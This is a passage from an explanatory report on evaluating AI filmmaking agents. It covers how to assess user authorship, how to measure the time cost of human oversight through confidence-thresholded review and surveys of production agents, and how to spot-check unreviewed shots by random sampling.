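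To assess authorship, the tester can ask users to mark which decisions in the finished film were theirs, then compare their answers with the project state. Someone might think they added the rain when the agent did, or forget that they asked for the green coat. The number of decisions is a poor measure of authorship because one decision about the ending may matter more than thirty about camera angles.

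*Bridging Creative Intent and Visual Quality* (Savytski, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes high-school students who made a ten-minute film with a system that needed their approval for every regeneration. A live audience rated the film 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.4 for an unrefined version. These ratings suggest that the revisions improved the film, but they don't measure how much control the students had or felt they had.

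### Measuring the cost of oversight

A system could pass every part of the test and still take up too much of the user's time. Two studies that Wang, Wen and colleagues cite help with measuring this. In the first, Chatrath and colleagues had 16 agent systems audit 750 cases from patient records and state a confidence for each verdict. Verdicts below a confidence threshold would go to a human reviewer. The reliability of the agent and reviewer together is

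R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the agent's accuracy on those cases, and h is the reviewer's success rate on the rest. The researchers chose the threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To pass, the lower 95% bound on R had to reach 76%.

Without human review, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to qualify at the 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of the 375 test cases (147), and Sonnet 5 only 29.6% (111). Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The formula implies that Sonnet 5 was right in about 84% of the cases that skipped review, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

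No human reviewed these cases; the researchers assumed that h, the reviewers' success rate, was 90%. GPT-5.4 would still qualify if h were 80.5%, and Sonnet 5 if it were 67.7%. Since people often miss silent defects, a studio should measure h by planting defects before relying on such a result. The comparison also depends on which confidence levels each model uses. One model needed far more review than another of equal accuracy, despite having a better confidence signal, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target.

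Counting reviews works when audits are similar to one another, but less well for a film, where watching a shot takes six seconds and reading a music license may take ten minutes. The harness can instead record the minutes a user spends on questions, monitoring, review and manual repairs. Dividing the total for all films by the number that meet the brief gives the user time per successful film. Two systems should be compared at the same success and detection rates, because a user can also reduce review time by checking less carefully.

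The second study, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025), shows how much working systems rely on people. It covers 86 agent systems in production or pilot use, mostly in business settings. Of the 60 respondents who were asked about and reported step counts, 68% said their agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Of the 31 who described their evaluation methods, 74% said they rely on human checks. If the user intervened every ten steps, they would have to do so 12 times over the film's 120 tool calls.

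The study doesn't measure the resources this work requires. Its data are from April to November 2025, so current agents may well run longer. Many respondents probably came from the researchers' own networks.

Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use a model to pick out doubtful results for experts, and have people check a random sample of the results the model was confident about. After the acceptance test, a studio could similarly have the user check a random sample of the shots that nobody had reviewed. If the user checks 29 and finds no defects, probably fewer than 10% of the unreviewed shots contain a defect that the user would notice.
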